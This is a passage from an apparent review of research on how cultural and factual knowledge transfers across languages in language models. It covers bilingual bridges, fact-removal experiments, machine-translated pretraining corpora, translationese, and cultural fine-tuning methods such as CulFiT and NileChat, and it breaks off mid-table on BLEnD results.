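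They first trained a model with half a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after deleting every non-Latin character. They then gave separate copies of it continued pretraining in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, about 750 million tokens each. Half of the new data was ordinary text and half was pairs of sentences that translate each other. For each language there were two versions of the training:

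- In the version with bridges, each sentence and its translation stood together in one document.
- In the version without bridges, the same sentences appeared as separate documents in random order.

Since both versions contain the same sentences, a difference in scores shows what the model gained from seeing translations side by side. Questions in Tibetan measure how much knowledge carried over from English, and questions in English measure the reverse. The Korean questions came from an existing test. GPT-4o wrote the others from a book on China's ethnic groups by the government's National Ethnic Affairs Commission, and native speakers checked them. Each question had four possible answers.

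With bridges, English-language scores improved for all four cultures, so knowledge transferred to English from every language. Gains from English were clear in Korean and Chinese but slight in Tibetan and Mongolian. The paper plots these differences as curves but doesn't give numerical values.

Zhang, Liao and Feng's explanation for the pattern is that a fact that appears more often in one language's text is more likely to transfer to another. For each question, they retrieved the 50 most relevant documents and had Llama 3.1 70B judge which contained the answer. The table gives the average number of times a fact appears per 10 million documents.

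| Culture | English text | Text in its own language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Han Chinese | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Tibetans | 1.5 | 91.9 | 62 |
| Mongols in China | 1.6 | 37.2 | 24 |

Facts about Tibetans were 62 times as dense in the Tibetan text as in the English text, so little could transfer from English. The search methods differed, with keyword search and machine translation used for Tibetan and Mongolian, but that is unlikely to explain ratios this large. Individual facts that transferred between languages were also more frequent in the source language's text. Those that transferred from English appeared 9.0 times in the English text on average, compared with 4.2 for all facts. Those that transferred into English appeared 4.7 times in the other language's text, compared with 2.2.

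A further test suggests that knowledge learned in English can reach Tibetan and Mongolian. The researchers wrote 3,073 questions about people from English-speaking countries who had articles in English Wikipedia but in none of the four other languages. Bridges raised accuracy on questions in those four languages by an average of 20%. But the names and answers stayed in English, which made the task easier, and the average does not show the result for Tibetan alone.

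The sentence pairs may have raised English scores without transferring any Tibetan facts, because training on Tibetan makes a model forget some of its English and the pairs may slow that forgetting. The analysis of individual facts is better evidence of transfer, because it counted only questions that the model had got wrong in English before any training on Tibetan. The model is also tiny by current standards, and its sentence pairs were parallel text that already existed. The result therefore shows the direction in which cultural facts tend to transfer, but not how much a developer would gain by translating a large collection of documents.

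### Removing a subject from the Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed the evidence for 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from Persian training text. They then continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on the remaining text, about 55 billion tokens. Any of these facts that the model knew in Persian should have come from English.

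Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were similar to the right one. For example, if a question asked where an Iranian was born, the wrong options were other large Iranian cities. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model got them right in English, and the first of these is the transfer score.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | If right in English | If wrong in English |
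|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Same amount removed at random, facts kept | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Deleting only the sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton was not enough, because the model could still connect the two from neighbouring sentences. Deleting every sentence that mentions Einstein lowered the transfer score to 39.9%. The last row shows that losing text did no harm by itself.

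Oji and colleagues call transfer "very limited" because, with a transfer score of 39.9%, most of the facts the model had learned in English failed to reach Persian. Even that score probably overstates transfer, since the model with no Persian training already scored 27.5%. If 27.5% is the share a model gets right by luck and superficial clues, then about 17% of the facts it knew in English transferred, since (39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5) = 0.17. Some transfer did take place, because the score was well above the 24.4% for facts the model got wrong in English.

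Deleting the sentences may make transfer look weaker than it is in practice, because a model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script has to recognise it before it can recall anything about him. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but no useful facts. Compared with plain deletion, this lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 28.0% when the model completed statements, but raised it by 2.9 points when the model answered questions. Familiarity with the name therefore made no consistent difference.

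The most important result for cultural knowledge is that the 114 facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world had a transfer score of 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the other 386. But the model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English (roughly 24 facts), about what guessing would give. It also got about six of those 24 right in Persian. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well English knowledge of Iran transfers to Persian, because the model had almost no such knowledge.

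The reason was again frequency. The typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for other subjects. It appeared about 40,000 times in the Persian text. Even for subjects mentioned one to ten million times in English, transfer reached only 51%, compared with 82% when the Persian text was complete.

Easier wrong options would have hidden these findings. When the researchers chose the wrong options at random, the score for Persian-related facts rose to 55.2%, above the 48.7% for other facts, because a Persian name was often enough to identify an Iranian city.

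### When transfer happens

Early in pretraining, models learn most of the facts they can later recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved versions of OLMo-7B, a mainly English model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. English accuracy reached about 80% after roughly 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off even earlier and at much lower accuracy, while Catalan, French and Spanish continued to improve.

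The best predictor of a right answer was the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. For each language, Liu, Wang and colleagues then found the frequency that best separated right answers from wrong ones and looked at the rarer facts that the model still got right. There were 7 of these in English, 209 in Arabic and 238 in Korean. They attribute most of them to transfer from English, which mainly took place early in training.

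That estimate is probably too high. In Arabic, "rare" meant fewer than 3,485 documents, so the model could have learned some of these facts from Arabic text. Many of the exceptions were also about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right. However, the sentences for these facts had internal representations closer to those of their English versions than the sentences for rare facts the model got wrong, which supports transfer. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate single words, likewise found two main phases of learning in early pretraining.

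If transfer does happen mainly at this stage, adding translated text only at the end of training may help less, but neither study tested this.

### Swapping single words

Full translation requires a capable translation system, which many low-resource languages lack. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, tried a simpler substitute called LINK. Before training, a program replaces randomly chosen words in the English text with their equivalents from a bilingual dictionary, here taken from Wiktionary. The program ignores grammar and context, so in one recipe it replaced "cinnamon" with *Zimtbaum* (a cinnamon tree) and the "stock" for the sauce with *Vorrat* (a store of supplies). LINK is meant to put German and English words next to each other often enough for the model to connect them.

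The main experiments used about 350 million tokens of each target language, mixed with far more English. The program altered 90% of the English documents and tried to replace 70% of the words in them. The table gives average scores on science, common-sense and language tests for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Target language | Target score, ordinary mix | Target score, LINK | English score, ordinary mix | English score, LINK |
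|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.5 | 44.5 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| French | 44.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 53.6 |
| Chinese | 47.8 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Hindi | 38.4 | 39.6 | 57.2 | 53.7 |

The target languages gained about a point each, and English lost more than that. Altering only the scientific part of the English text, about 4.5% of the total, kept English within a point of its original score. This preserved half of the gain in German, more than half in French and Chinese, and none in Hindi.

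Results for truly low-resource languages were mixed. At 1.3 billion parameters, LINK raised the average score slightly in Yoruba, left it unchanged in Swahili and lowered it in Igbo and Amharic. Amharic scores were highest with no English text. A smaller model improved in all four languages. Dictionary size may partly explain the mixed results, since the German dictionary had 48,195 entries and the Yoruba one about 700. When the researchers cut the German dictionary to a tenth of its size, most of the benefit disappeared.

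None of these tests measures cultural knowledge, and higher scores need not mean that facts transferred between languages. LINK may mainly improve the model's command of the language. In Gaber and colleagues' tests with invented facts, random word swaps raised the value of a foreign document only from 0.9% to 2.2% of a native one. Replacing every Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised it to 12.6%, and the same method raised it to 23.3% for Russian. Shuffling the dictionary so that words no longer matched in meaning gave only 3.0% for Arabic, which shows that the match matters.

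This stronger method makes Arabic text about 30% longer in tokens, and it is particularly weak on cultural terms. A dictionary can replace the name of a local dish with the nearest English food or spell it out in Latin letters, but either way, information about what the dish is and when people eat it has to come from the surrounding text.

### Which way to translate cultural facts

For cultural facts, the evidence favours translating text from the local language into other languages. Tibetan text contained far more information about Tibetans than English text did, as did Persian text about Persian subjects. Translating English documents into Persian would give a model more Persian to learn from and more knowledge of subjects that are well covered in English, but few of the missing facts about Iran.

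Who benefits from translated training data depends on the language they ask in. Translating Persian articles into English helps people who ask about Iran in English, and it may help Persian speakers whose model reasons better in English. It adds no new facts for people who ask in Persian, because the original articles could already be in the training data. The first step for them is to collect more Persian text and train on it. Translating articles from one smaller language into another can also be useful, since Hausa text, for example, is unlikely to contain the answer to a Hausa speaker's question about Iran.

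The evidence for outward translation is still indirect. It consists of which languages the facts appear in, how facts transferred between languages in one very small model, and weaker signs such as the Hindi scores in *ECLeKTic*. A direct test would train three otherwise identical models: one with local documents translated into English, one with English documents translated into the local language, and one with the same amount of extra native text. It would then test each model in both languages on questions written by local people. None of these studies ran such a test, and none measured the transfer of cultural facts to or from an African language, although *BLEnD*'s lowest scores were for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria.

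## Pretraining on machine-translated text

Cultural facts appear mostly in local text, but developers who translate training data usually start from English, partly because they have better tools for picking out good English pages. Translation can greatly increase the amount of text available in a small language. Oepen and colleagues' web collection has about 1 billion tokens of Maltese, while MultiSynt/MT, a translated collection from 2026, has 178 billion.

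All of those 178 billion tokens were translated from English web pages. A model can learn Maltese from them, but the names, places and habits in the text are still those of the English pages. A translated guide to American taxes still gives American deadlines, and a model trained on it could repeat them to someone in Malta.

### How a translated corpus is made

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of system to translate about 155 million documents, or 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. They drew the documents at random from the highest-rated part of Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered collection of English web pages.

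Small translation models from the OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT projects, with 75 to 230 million parameters, covered all 36 languages. They translate roughly one sentence at a time, so a program splits each document into sentences and then reassembles the translations. This takes little compute, but a single sentence may not make clear what "it" refers to, and the same term can be translated differently in neighbouring sentences. Tower+, a family of language models built for translation, handled longer passages. A version with 9 billion parameters covered 16 languages, and one with 72 billion covered five of those. In a blind comparison of six systems in seven languages, with one native speaker rating ten documents per language, Tower+ ranked first in all seven.

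The result is 4.8 trillion tokens, counting each language once. That is more than 36 times 100 billion, or 3.6 trillion, because the same content takes more tokens in most languages than in English. The same documents come to 104 billion tokens in Spanish and 178 billion in Maltese.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, had earlier built TransWebEdu in much the same way. They translated 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages, sentence by sentence, using a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the NLLB translation model. The corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

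Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built FineTranslations by translating in the opposite direction, into English. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the company used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate web text in more than 500 languages from FineWeb2. It took at most 50 billion tokens per language and left out languages in which religious texts and Wikipedia made up half or more of the material, which probably removed many of the smallest languages. Each entry includes both the original and the translation, because the dataset is mainly meant for training better systems to translate from English into other languages.

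The evidence on Tibetan and Persian favours this direction for cultural facts, since the source text is local. Hugging Face reports that the English versions keep much of the cultural content of the originals. In the experiments InfoQ describes, models trained on this translated English performed similarly to models trained on FineWeb, a collection of native English. Similar overall scores don't show whether a model learned anything about, say, Telugu weddings. Measuring that would require a test of cultural knowledge, ideally with a third model trained on the untranslated originals.

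### Translationese

Translated text differs from native text even when the translator is a skilled human. The linguist Martin Gellerstam called the difference "translationese" in a 1986 study of novels translated from English into Swedish. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) summarises later research, which found that translations tend to use simpler words and sentences, spell out what the original left implicit, and use more conventional phrasing. They also carry traces of the source language, for instance in word order. Machine translation narrows the vocabulary further.

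A simple program can tell translated text from native text by its use of small words such as pronouns and prepositions. In one study, a program did this more reliably than professional translators. Such programs can also identify the source language, so English translated from Swedish differs in consistent ways from English translated from Tamil. Linguists call these varieties "dialects" of translationese.

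Kunz tested how these dialects affect a model. She trained separate 125-million-parameter models on English text from FineTranslations, one for each of 24 source languages, and compared them with models trained on native English. One set of models had 100 megabytes of text and another had up to a gigabyte. The translated training text was itself less varied, with between 351,000 (from Kinyarwanda) and 611,000 (from Javanese) distinct word forms in 100 megabytes, compared with about 836,000 in native English.

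The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 15 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on native English web pages. The best translated model, trained on text translated from Swedish, had 21.0, and the one trained on text translated from Ukrainian had 26.0. The test pages came from the same collection as the native training text, which exaggerates the difference. On travel guides the gap was smaller, with 15.6 for the native model and 16.9 for the best translated one.

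Training on translated text harmed grammar less. When tested on whether they preferred a correct sentence over an incorrect one, the model trained on a gigabyte of native text was right just over 75% of the time, and the models trained on translations scored between 69.0% (from Javanese) and 74.4% (from Swedish), counting only source languages with enough text for a fair comparison. With only 100 megabytes of training text, there was no clear difference.

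A better translation system would probably help with the first problem more than the second. Perplexity tended to be lower for source languages that Gemma translates well (a correlation of −0.86). Translation quality had no clear relation to grammar scores, which rose with the similarity between the source language's sentence structure and that of English (0.61). These results are all for translation into English, which machines do best, so machine-translated Amharic or Maltese is likely to be further from the native language.

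In 10 megabytes of English translated from Telugu, a program counted 45,654 mentions of people, compared with 24,694 in native English. Most of the other models predicted this text badly, but those trained on English translated from the neighbouring languages Kannada and Tamil did better, possibly because the same names occur in their training text. Translation keeps names from the source, which is useful for teaching an English-speaking model about south India but much less useful for teaching a Telugu-speaking model from American web pages. Kunz did not test cultural knowledge. Her native and translated samples also differ in subject matter, so translation alone does not explain even the perplexity gap.

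### Results on standard tests

Idahl and colleagues tested how useful translated text is by training models that differed only in their training text. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The native baseline used HPLT 2.0, an earlier version of the web collection by Oepen and colleagues. The main comparison uses translations from the small OPUS-MT models and averages results from a broad set of tests across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish.

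The translated-text models reached the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native models used. After the full 100 billion, they scored about 15% higher in relative terms (for example, 46 instead of 40). Leaked test questions do not explain the lead. About 35,000 of the 155 million source documents overlapped with test material, but a smaller model trained without them learned just as fast.

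Source quality is a much more serious alternative explanation. The translated text came from the best-rated English pages, whereas the native text passed through a different, less selective filter. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the whole gain could come from better source pages rather than from translation. A fair test would filter the native text just as strictly. For a small language, though, strict filtering would leave very little text, so developers often have to choose between translations of good pages and a small amount of native text of mixed quality.

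They also trained each model only once and at one size, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. The five languages in the main result all have more than 60 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0. Nobody has tested the corpus on Maltese or Irish, for which it increases the supply of text more than 150-fold. The 36 languages do not include Amharic, Hausa or Assamese.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence for smaller languages. Their model, TransWebLLM, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of TransWebEdu. On tests of science, common sense and reading, it scored 44.4 in Swahili, compared with 40.2 for a version of Google's Gemma twice its size. In Welsh it scored 38.7, compared with 37.1 for a larger model built for British languages. However, these tests require little or no local knowledge.

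### Tests that resemble the training text

Many standard tests are themselves translations from English, which could favour a model trained on translated English. Idahl and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how close the test questions were to each body of training text. A separate model turned every document and question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. For each question, they found the 20 nearest documents in a combined pool of native and translated text and calculated

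translated share = translated documents among the 20 / 20

A share of 0.5 would mean that both kinds of text cover the subject equally well. The average share was 0.82 for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so about 16 of the 20 nearest documents were translations. It was 0.53 for HellaSwag, a set of questions about how an everyday description continues. No test in the comparison averaged below 0.5.

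They also divided the Spanish pool into 2,000 groups of similar documents. Translations made up an average of 72% of the documents in groups that contained an ARC-Challenge question, and 47% in the other groups.

A developer who wants a model to answer science questions may be happy with this, because well-filtered English pages evidently explain a lot of science. But the 15% lead depends partly on which subjects the tests cover. The vectors may also capture style as well as meaning, in which case translated questions would look closer to translated documents simply because both contain translationese. Idahl and colleagues describe the similarity but do not claim that it caused the higher scores.

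Standard tests were also poor at detecting bad translation. In Swedish, models trained on text from OPUS-MT and from the two Tower+ systems scored almost the same, although human raters had easily told the translations apart. Wang and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced NLLB with the language model Mistral 7B, which translates longer passages. The average score over four languages was 46.7 with NLLB and 47.2 with Mistral.

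The models differed when they had to write. Idahl and colleagues gave them 100 sentence openings in each of five languages and used another model, DeepSeek V3.1, to compare the continuations with those of the native baseline. DeepSeek rated the Tower+ models as more fluent than the OPUS-MT one, and all three as at least as good as the baseline. In 482 blind comparisons, however, human voters preferred the native model more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated one only in Bokmål, the more widely used of Norway's two written standards. The votes are too few to settle the matter, with 243 for Swedish and 20 for Spanish, and they pool good and bad translation systems, but they are a reason not to rely on DeepSeek's ratings.

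### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

Of these studies, only the one by Idahl and colleagues, on Norwegian, directly compares how native and translated pretraining text affect local knowledge. They trained four models with the same design. Two used native text, from HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0, and two used MultiSynt/MT, one translated by OPUS-MT and the other by the smaller Tower+ model. The team tested each model at 11 points during training on NorEval, a collection of human-written Norwegian tests.

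In one of these tests, the model has to complete an idiom. Another uses quizzes from the public broadcaster NRK that mix questions about Norway with general knowledge. On both, each native-text model beat each translated-text model throughout training. The same happened in Nynorsk, the other written standard. The native-text models also finished ahead on average across all 33 versions of the tests.

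Later in training, the models trained on translated text did lead on Norwegian adaptations of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two American tests of common sense and elementary science. So the ranking of the two training sets can reverse depending on whether the questions were first written in English or came from Norway.

The source-quality problem weakens the 15% figure but does not weaken the Norwegian result in the same way, because the translated pages had passed the stricter filter and the models trained on them still did worse than those trained on native text. The native-text models also did not have more text to learn from. HPLT 3.0 has about 53 billion tokens of Norwegian, so a model training on 100 billion tokens would have to repeat much of it, while the Tower+ translations alone exceed 200 billion.

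The experiment nevertheless does not isolate the effect of translation, because the two kinds of text differ in subject as well as in wording. Norwegians say they are born with skis on their feet, but a system translating English pages will rarely produce that phrase. The pages also have little about Norwegian television or local politics, and even a perfect translation could not add it. Performance on idioms probably suffers from both problems, and performance on quiz questions mainly from the second. One way to separate the two problems would be to translate the native Norwegian pages into English and back, then train a model on the result. Any drop compared with the original pages would come from translation alone, and the rest of the gap between native and translated text would come from the choice of source.

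### Adding native text afterwards

If translated text teaches general skills and native text teaches local ones, a developer could train mostly on translated text and then add a little native text. Wang and colleagues did this with TransWebLLM. They continued its pretraining for about 90 billion tokens, half from TransWebEdu and half from general web text in the ten languages. Each language therefore got about 4.5 billion tokens of general web text, compared with about 150 billion tokens per language in the first stage.

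They measured the effect on local knowledge with COPAL-ID, a set of Indonesian questions about cause and effect in everyday situations. Native speakers wrote the questions from scratch, in standard Indonesian and in the colloquial form used in Jakarta. Each has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Standard tests in Indonesian | COPAL-ID |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.2 | 53.3 |
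| TransWebLLM | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| TransWebLLM with added web text | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Sailor2 1B, built for South-East Asia | 49.4 | 62.6 |

After training almost entirely on translations, TransWebLLM scored higher than Qwen2.5 on the standard tests but no better than chance on COPAL-ID. Adding web text raised its score by 2.2 points on the standard tests, by 8.8 points on COPAL-ID, and from 63.0% to 76.5% on a test of French vocabulary. Sailor2 scored slightly lower than the final TransWebLLM on the standard tests but was still five points ahead on COPAL-ID's Indonesian situations.

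This result is encouraging for anyone with only a few billion tokens of native text, but it doesn't cleanly test translation either. The new pages were general web text while the old ones were educational, so the model may have gained from training on text about ordinary life, whether native or translated. It also trained for longer. A control model that continued training on translations of general English web pages would have settled both points.

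Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, studied the same two-stage approach in more detail with smaller models. They used OPUS-MT to translate about 4 billion tokens of English into Indonesian and Tamil, then trained models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. They trained some models only on translated text, some only on native text (4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian or 5 billion of Tamil), and others on translated text followed by 1 billion native tokens in Indonesian or 2.5 billion in Tamil.

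Larger models trained only on translations were generally better at predicting native text, so the extra capacity did not go entirely into learning the translator's quirks. Further training on native text helped more. Given the same amount of native text, a model first trained on translations predicted native text better than one trained on native text alone, and in Tamil it even beat the model trained on all 5 billion native tokens.

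The next table gives results for the largest models. For sentiment and toxicity, Velasco and Roque first fine-tuned every model on the same set of examples machine-translated from English.

| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
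| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

Guessing on the grammar test would score 50, so the test did not detect any grammar that the Indonesian model had learned from translations. Native text made little difference to sentiment classification, which is judging whether a review is positive or negative. It mattered more for toxicity, where a model with no pretraining scored 41.0, translated text added about 4 points, and native text added nearly 14. What counts as an insult depends on local usage, and translated English pages contain little information about insults in Jakarta.

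Recognising insults is different from knowing customs, and Velasco and Roque state that their work does not address the transfer of cultural knowledge. The model trained on native Indonesian text also had about 50% more text than the one trained on translations, which may explain some of its lead.

They also tried simplifying the English before translating it, on the theory that easier sentences produce fewer errors. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the source text in plainer words, which cut the number of distinct words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Models trained on the simplified versions predicted native text worse at every size. In one example, the source explained the saying "his bark is worse than his bite", and Llama reduced this to a statement that the person is grumpy but won't hurt you. A translator might have found a local equivalent for the saying if the rewrite had kept it.

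### Translation with local material

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) treated the missing local content and the missing language as separate problems. They wanted a model for people who speak Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, two dialects with many speakers but relatively little written text. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and used Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, to produce new training text in three ways.

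1. Command R+ translated 5.5 million educational English texts into each dialect, for general knowledge and fluency.
2. It wrote stories, essays, reviews, blog posts and conversations in the voice of invented local people. The researchers built 1,200 of these characters from Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They also supplied local news or Wikipedia articles to write about, plus proverbs and lines from television.
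3. A program searched the web for 4,500 Egyptian and 6,500 Moroccan topics, such as dishes, festivals and crafts, and collected the pages it found.

The second method produced more natural dialect as well as more local content. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how dialectal a text is, the generated local texts averaged 0.84 for Egyptian and 0.72 for Moroccan. The translated articles averaged 0.45 and 0.32, partly because scientific terms stayed in standard Arabic.

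The researchers mixed this data with a much larger amount of existing text, mainly in English and standard Arabic, to preserve what the model had already learned. Translations made up about 4% of the 98.6 billion words in the mix, generated local texts 0.6% and the retrieved pages 0.1%.

On Palm, a test of knowledge about Arab countries, another model scored the answers from 0 to 10. NileChat scored 5.72 on Egypt and 5.86 on Morocco, compared with 2.86 and 2.31 for the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-3B. Morocco's score started below Egypt's and ended about level with it, so in this small case the average rose without widening the gap between cultures. Gemma 3 4B scored 7.61 on Egypt, higher than NileChat, but the scoring model was a larger Gemma model, which may have inflated that score.

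These scores reflect all of NileChat's training, so they cannot show how much translation contributed. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on more than 130,000 questions and answers about local culture, which they generated from the retrieved pages, and that alone could have raised its Palm scores considerably. To isolate the effect of translation, they would need one version of NileChat trained without the translated articles and another without the local material, both with the same fine-tuning.

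A comparison with Atlas-Chat-9B, a Moroccan Arabic model trained partly on translated instructions, suggests that the local material was the more important part. Atlas-Chat scored higher than NileChat on reading comprehension in Moroccan Arabic (74.1% to 70.3%) but lower on Moroccan culture (4.84 to 5.86), despite being three times the size. This is only weak evidence, because the two models started from different base models.

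The approach requires a large model that already writes the language well. El Mekki and colleagues expect this to rule out languages with very little text, such as Berber, which millions of Moroccans speak. They also note that news and encyclopedia articles seldom spell out humour, sarcasm or unspoken rules, so the texts generated from them contain little of these.

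## Fine-tuning on translated and locally adapted examples

Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining, and a few thousand examples can noticeably change how a model replies. They can teach the model new facts or make facts it already has easier to recall in a particular language.

Most public fine-tuning data contains little about culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data. The model labeled 65% of the documents from a multilingual pretraining collection as having cultural content, but only 12% of the prompts from a general fine-tuning set and under 1% of those from a reasoning set made up mostly of mathematics. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain a drop that large. The share of prompts with cultural content was 68%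 in the Aya Dataset, for which a multilingual community of volunteers wrote the prompts.

### CulFiT step by step

*CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on corrections of the models' own mistakes about customs. A separate generator model wrote most of the training material.

1. The generator takes short statements about customs from existing, mostly English collections, groups them by topic and turns each group into a paragraph.
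2. It writes a question that the paragraph can answer, and a reference answer based on the paragraph.
3. The model that needs training answers the same question.
4. The generator splits both answers into single facts and checks whether the model's answer agrees with each reference fact, contradicts it or leaves it out. In an example about eggs in Chinese culture, the model mentioned fertility and new life but not blessings, so the generator noted the omission.
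5. It combines these notes into a critique, then translates the question, both answers and the critique into languages relevant to the culture.
6. It translates the result back into English and checks that the meaning has not changed.
7. The model trains on the question, its own answer and the critique as input, with the reference answer as the desired output.

The back-translation check detects lost or distorted meaning, but not stilted wording. It can also miss consistent mistakes, such as the wrong local name for a dish, because the same generator translates in both directions.

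These steps gave 25,344 English examples and 20,140 in other languages. A second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), used 16,334 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Feng and colleagues rated answers by counting matching facts:

precision = facts in the model's answer that match the reference / all facts in the model's answer

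recall = reference facts that the model's answer covers / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model states four facts and three of them match three of the six reference facts, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

On GlobalCultureQA, a set of 1,104 open questions in 23 languages, Llama's F1 rose from 64.5 to 72.9, about level with GPT-4o at 72.8. Its precision rose by 12.2 points and its recall by only 2.3, so the model mainly learned to leave out content absent from the reference answers. Qwen's F1 rose by 2.0 points. Feng and colleagues built this test with the same method as the training data, so the models may have scored higher by imitating the generator's way of answering. On CulturalBench, which is more independent, Llama rose from 66.5% to 73.1% and Qwen from 68.9% to 72.9%.

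Some of the generated material has little to do with local knowledge. One sample question is how a hand-tufted rug called Whisper, made with English wool, reflects China's textile heritage. Another is how kinship affects altruism in France, and its reference answer describes a tendency that researchers have found in many cultures.

### What the multilingual part adds

Feng and colleagues also trained versions of Llama without some of the ingredients and tested them on GlobalCultureQA.

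| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.5 |
| CulFiT without critiques | 68.6 |
| CulFiT with English examples only | 70.8 |
| Full CulFiT | 72.9 |

English examples alone produced 6.3 of the 8.4 points gained. The other languages added about 2.1 points, half as much as the critiques did. Even this figure may overstate the value of translation, because the English-only version had 44% fewer fine-tuning examples. A version with 20,140 extra English examples would have been a fairer comparison.

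The full model improved more in other languages than in English on 150 exam questions about subjects such as world religions and sociology. Llama went from 49.6% to 50.1% in English, and from 52.0% to 62.5% on average in translations into 14 languages. Qwen gained 0.2 points in English and 4.0 in the translations. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the models' command of the languages, or their recall in them, rather than added new knowledge. But the English-only version was not tested on these questions, and Llama scored lower in English than in translation even before fine-tuning, which is odd and suggests a problem with answer formats.

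On BLEnD's everyday questions, asked in the local language with the country named in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama's average from 44.6 to 48.0. Fifteen of the sixteen places gained, including West Java (12.4 to 20.1), Assam (15.1 to 21.8) and Ethiopia (8.3 to 12.3), while Northern Nigeria gained less than a point. But the US gained 3.0 points and the UK 6.8, so the gap between the best and worst places only shrank from 74.2 to 73.1. Qwen's average rose from 42.0 to 45.2, and its gap grew from 67.1 to 68.5. Feng and colleagues wrote that drawing examples evenly from over 100 countries effectively reduces cultural bias, but in these results the averages rose while the gaps stayed almost the same.

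### Learning from the steadier language

CulFiT relies on a separate generator to write the reference answers. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) adapted CulFiT to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers and dropped the DPO stage, which they considered ineffective. To select training data, their method relies on the language in which the model's answers vary least, the same criterion used in the rule that answers a user in the most self-consistent language.

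1. Llama writes questions from English statements about customs, and Google Translate puts each question into the main language of the country concerned.
2. Llama answers each question N times in English and N times in the local language.
3. A separate program turns every answer into a vector, so that the researchers can calculate a consistency score for each language:

C = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(e(a_i), e(a_j))

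Here e(a_i) is the vector for answer i, and the sum runs over every pair of answers in that language. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. C is the average similarity across all pairs of answers. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, C is 0.8.

4. The language with the higher C counts as the stronger one. The method picks the answer there that is most similar to the others, and Google Translate puts it into the weaker language as the reference answer.
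5. Llama compares one of its own answers in the weaker language with this reference and writes a critique.
6. Llama trains on a dialogue made up of the question, its original answer, the critique and the reference answer.

The training set had 6,675 examples: 5,007 cultural ones and 1,668 general ones from the Aya Dataset. The model learns to produce its original answer and then the correction, whereas CulFiT uses the original answer only as input. This difference could matter because someone who asks a single question sees only the first answer.

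### Results on BLEnD

Soegeng and colleagues tested the model on all sixteen places, in English and in the local language, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results for seven of the places.

| | English, before | English, after | Local language, before | Local language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
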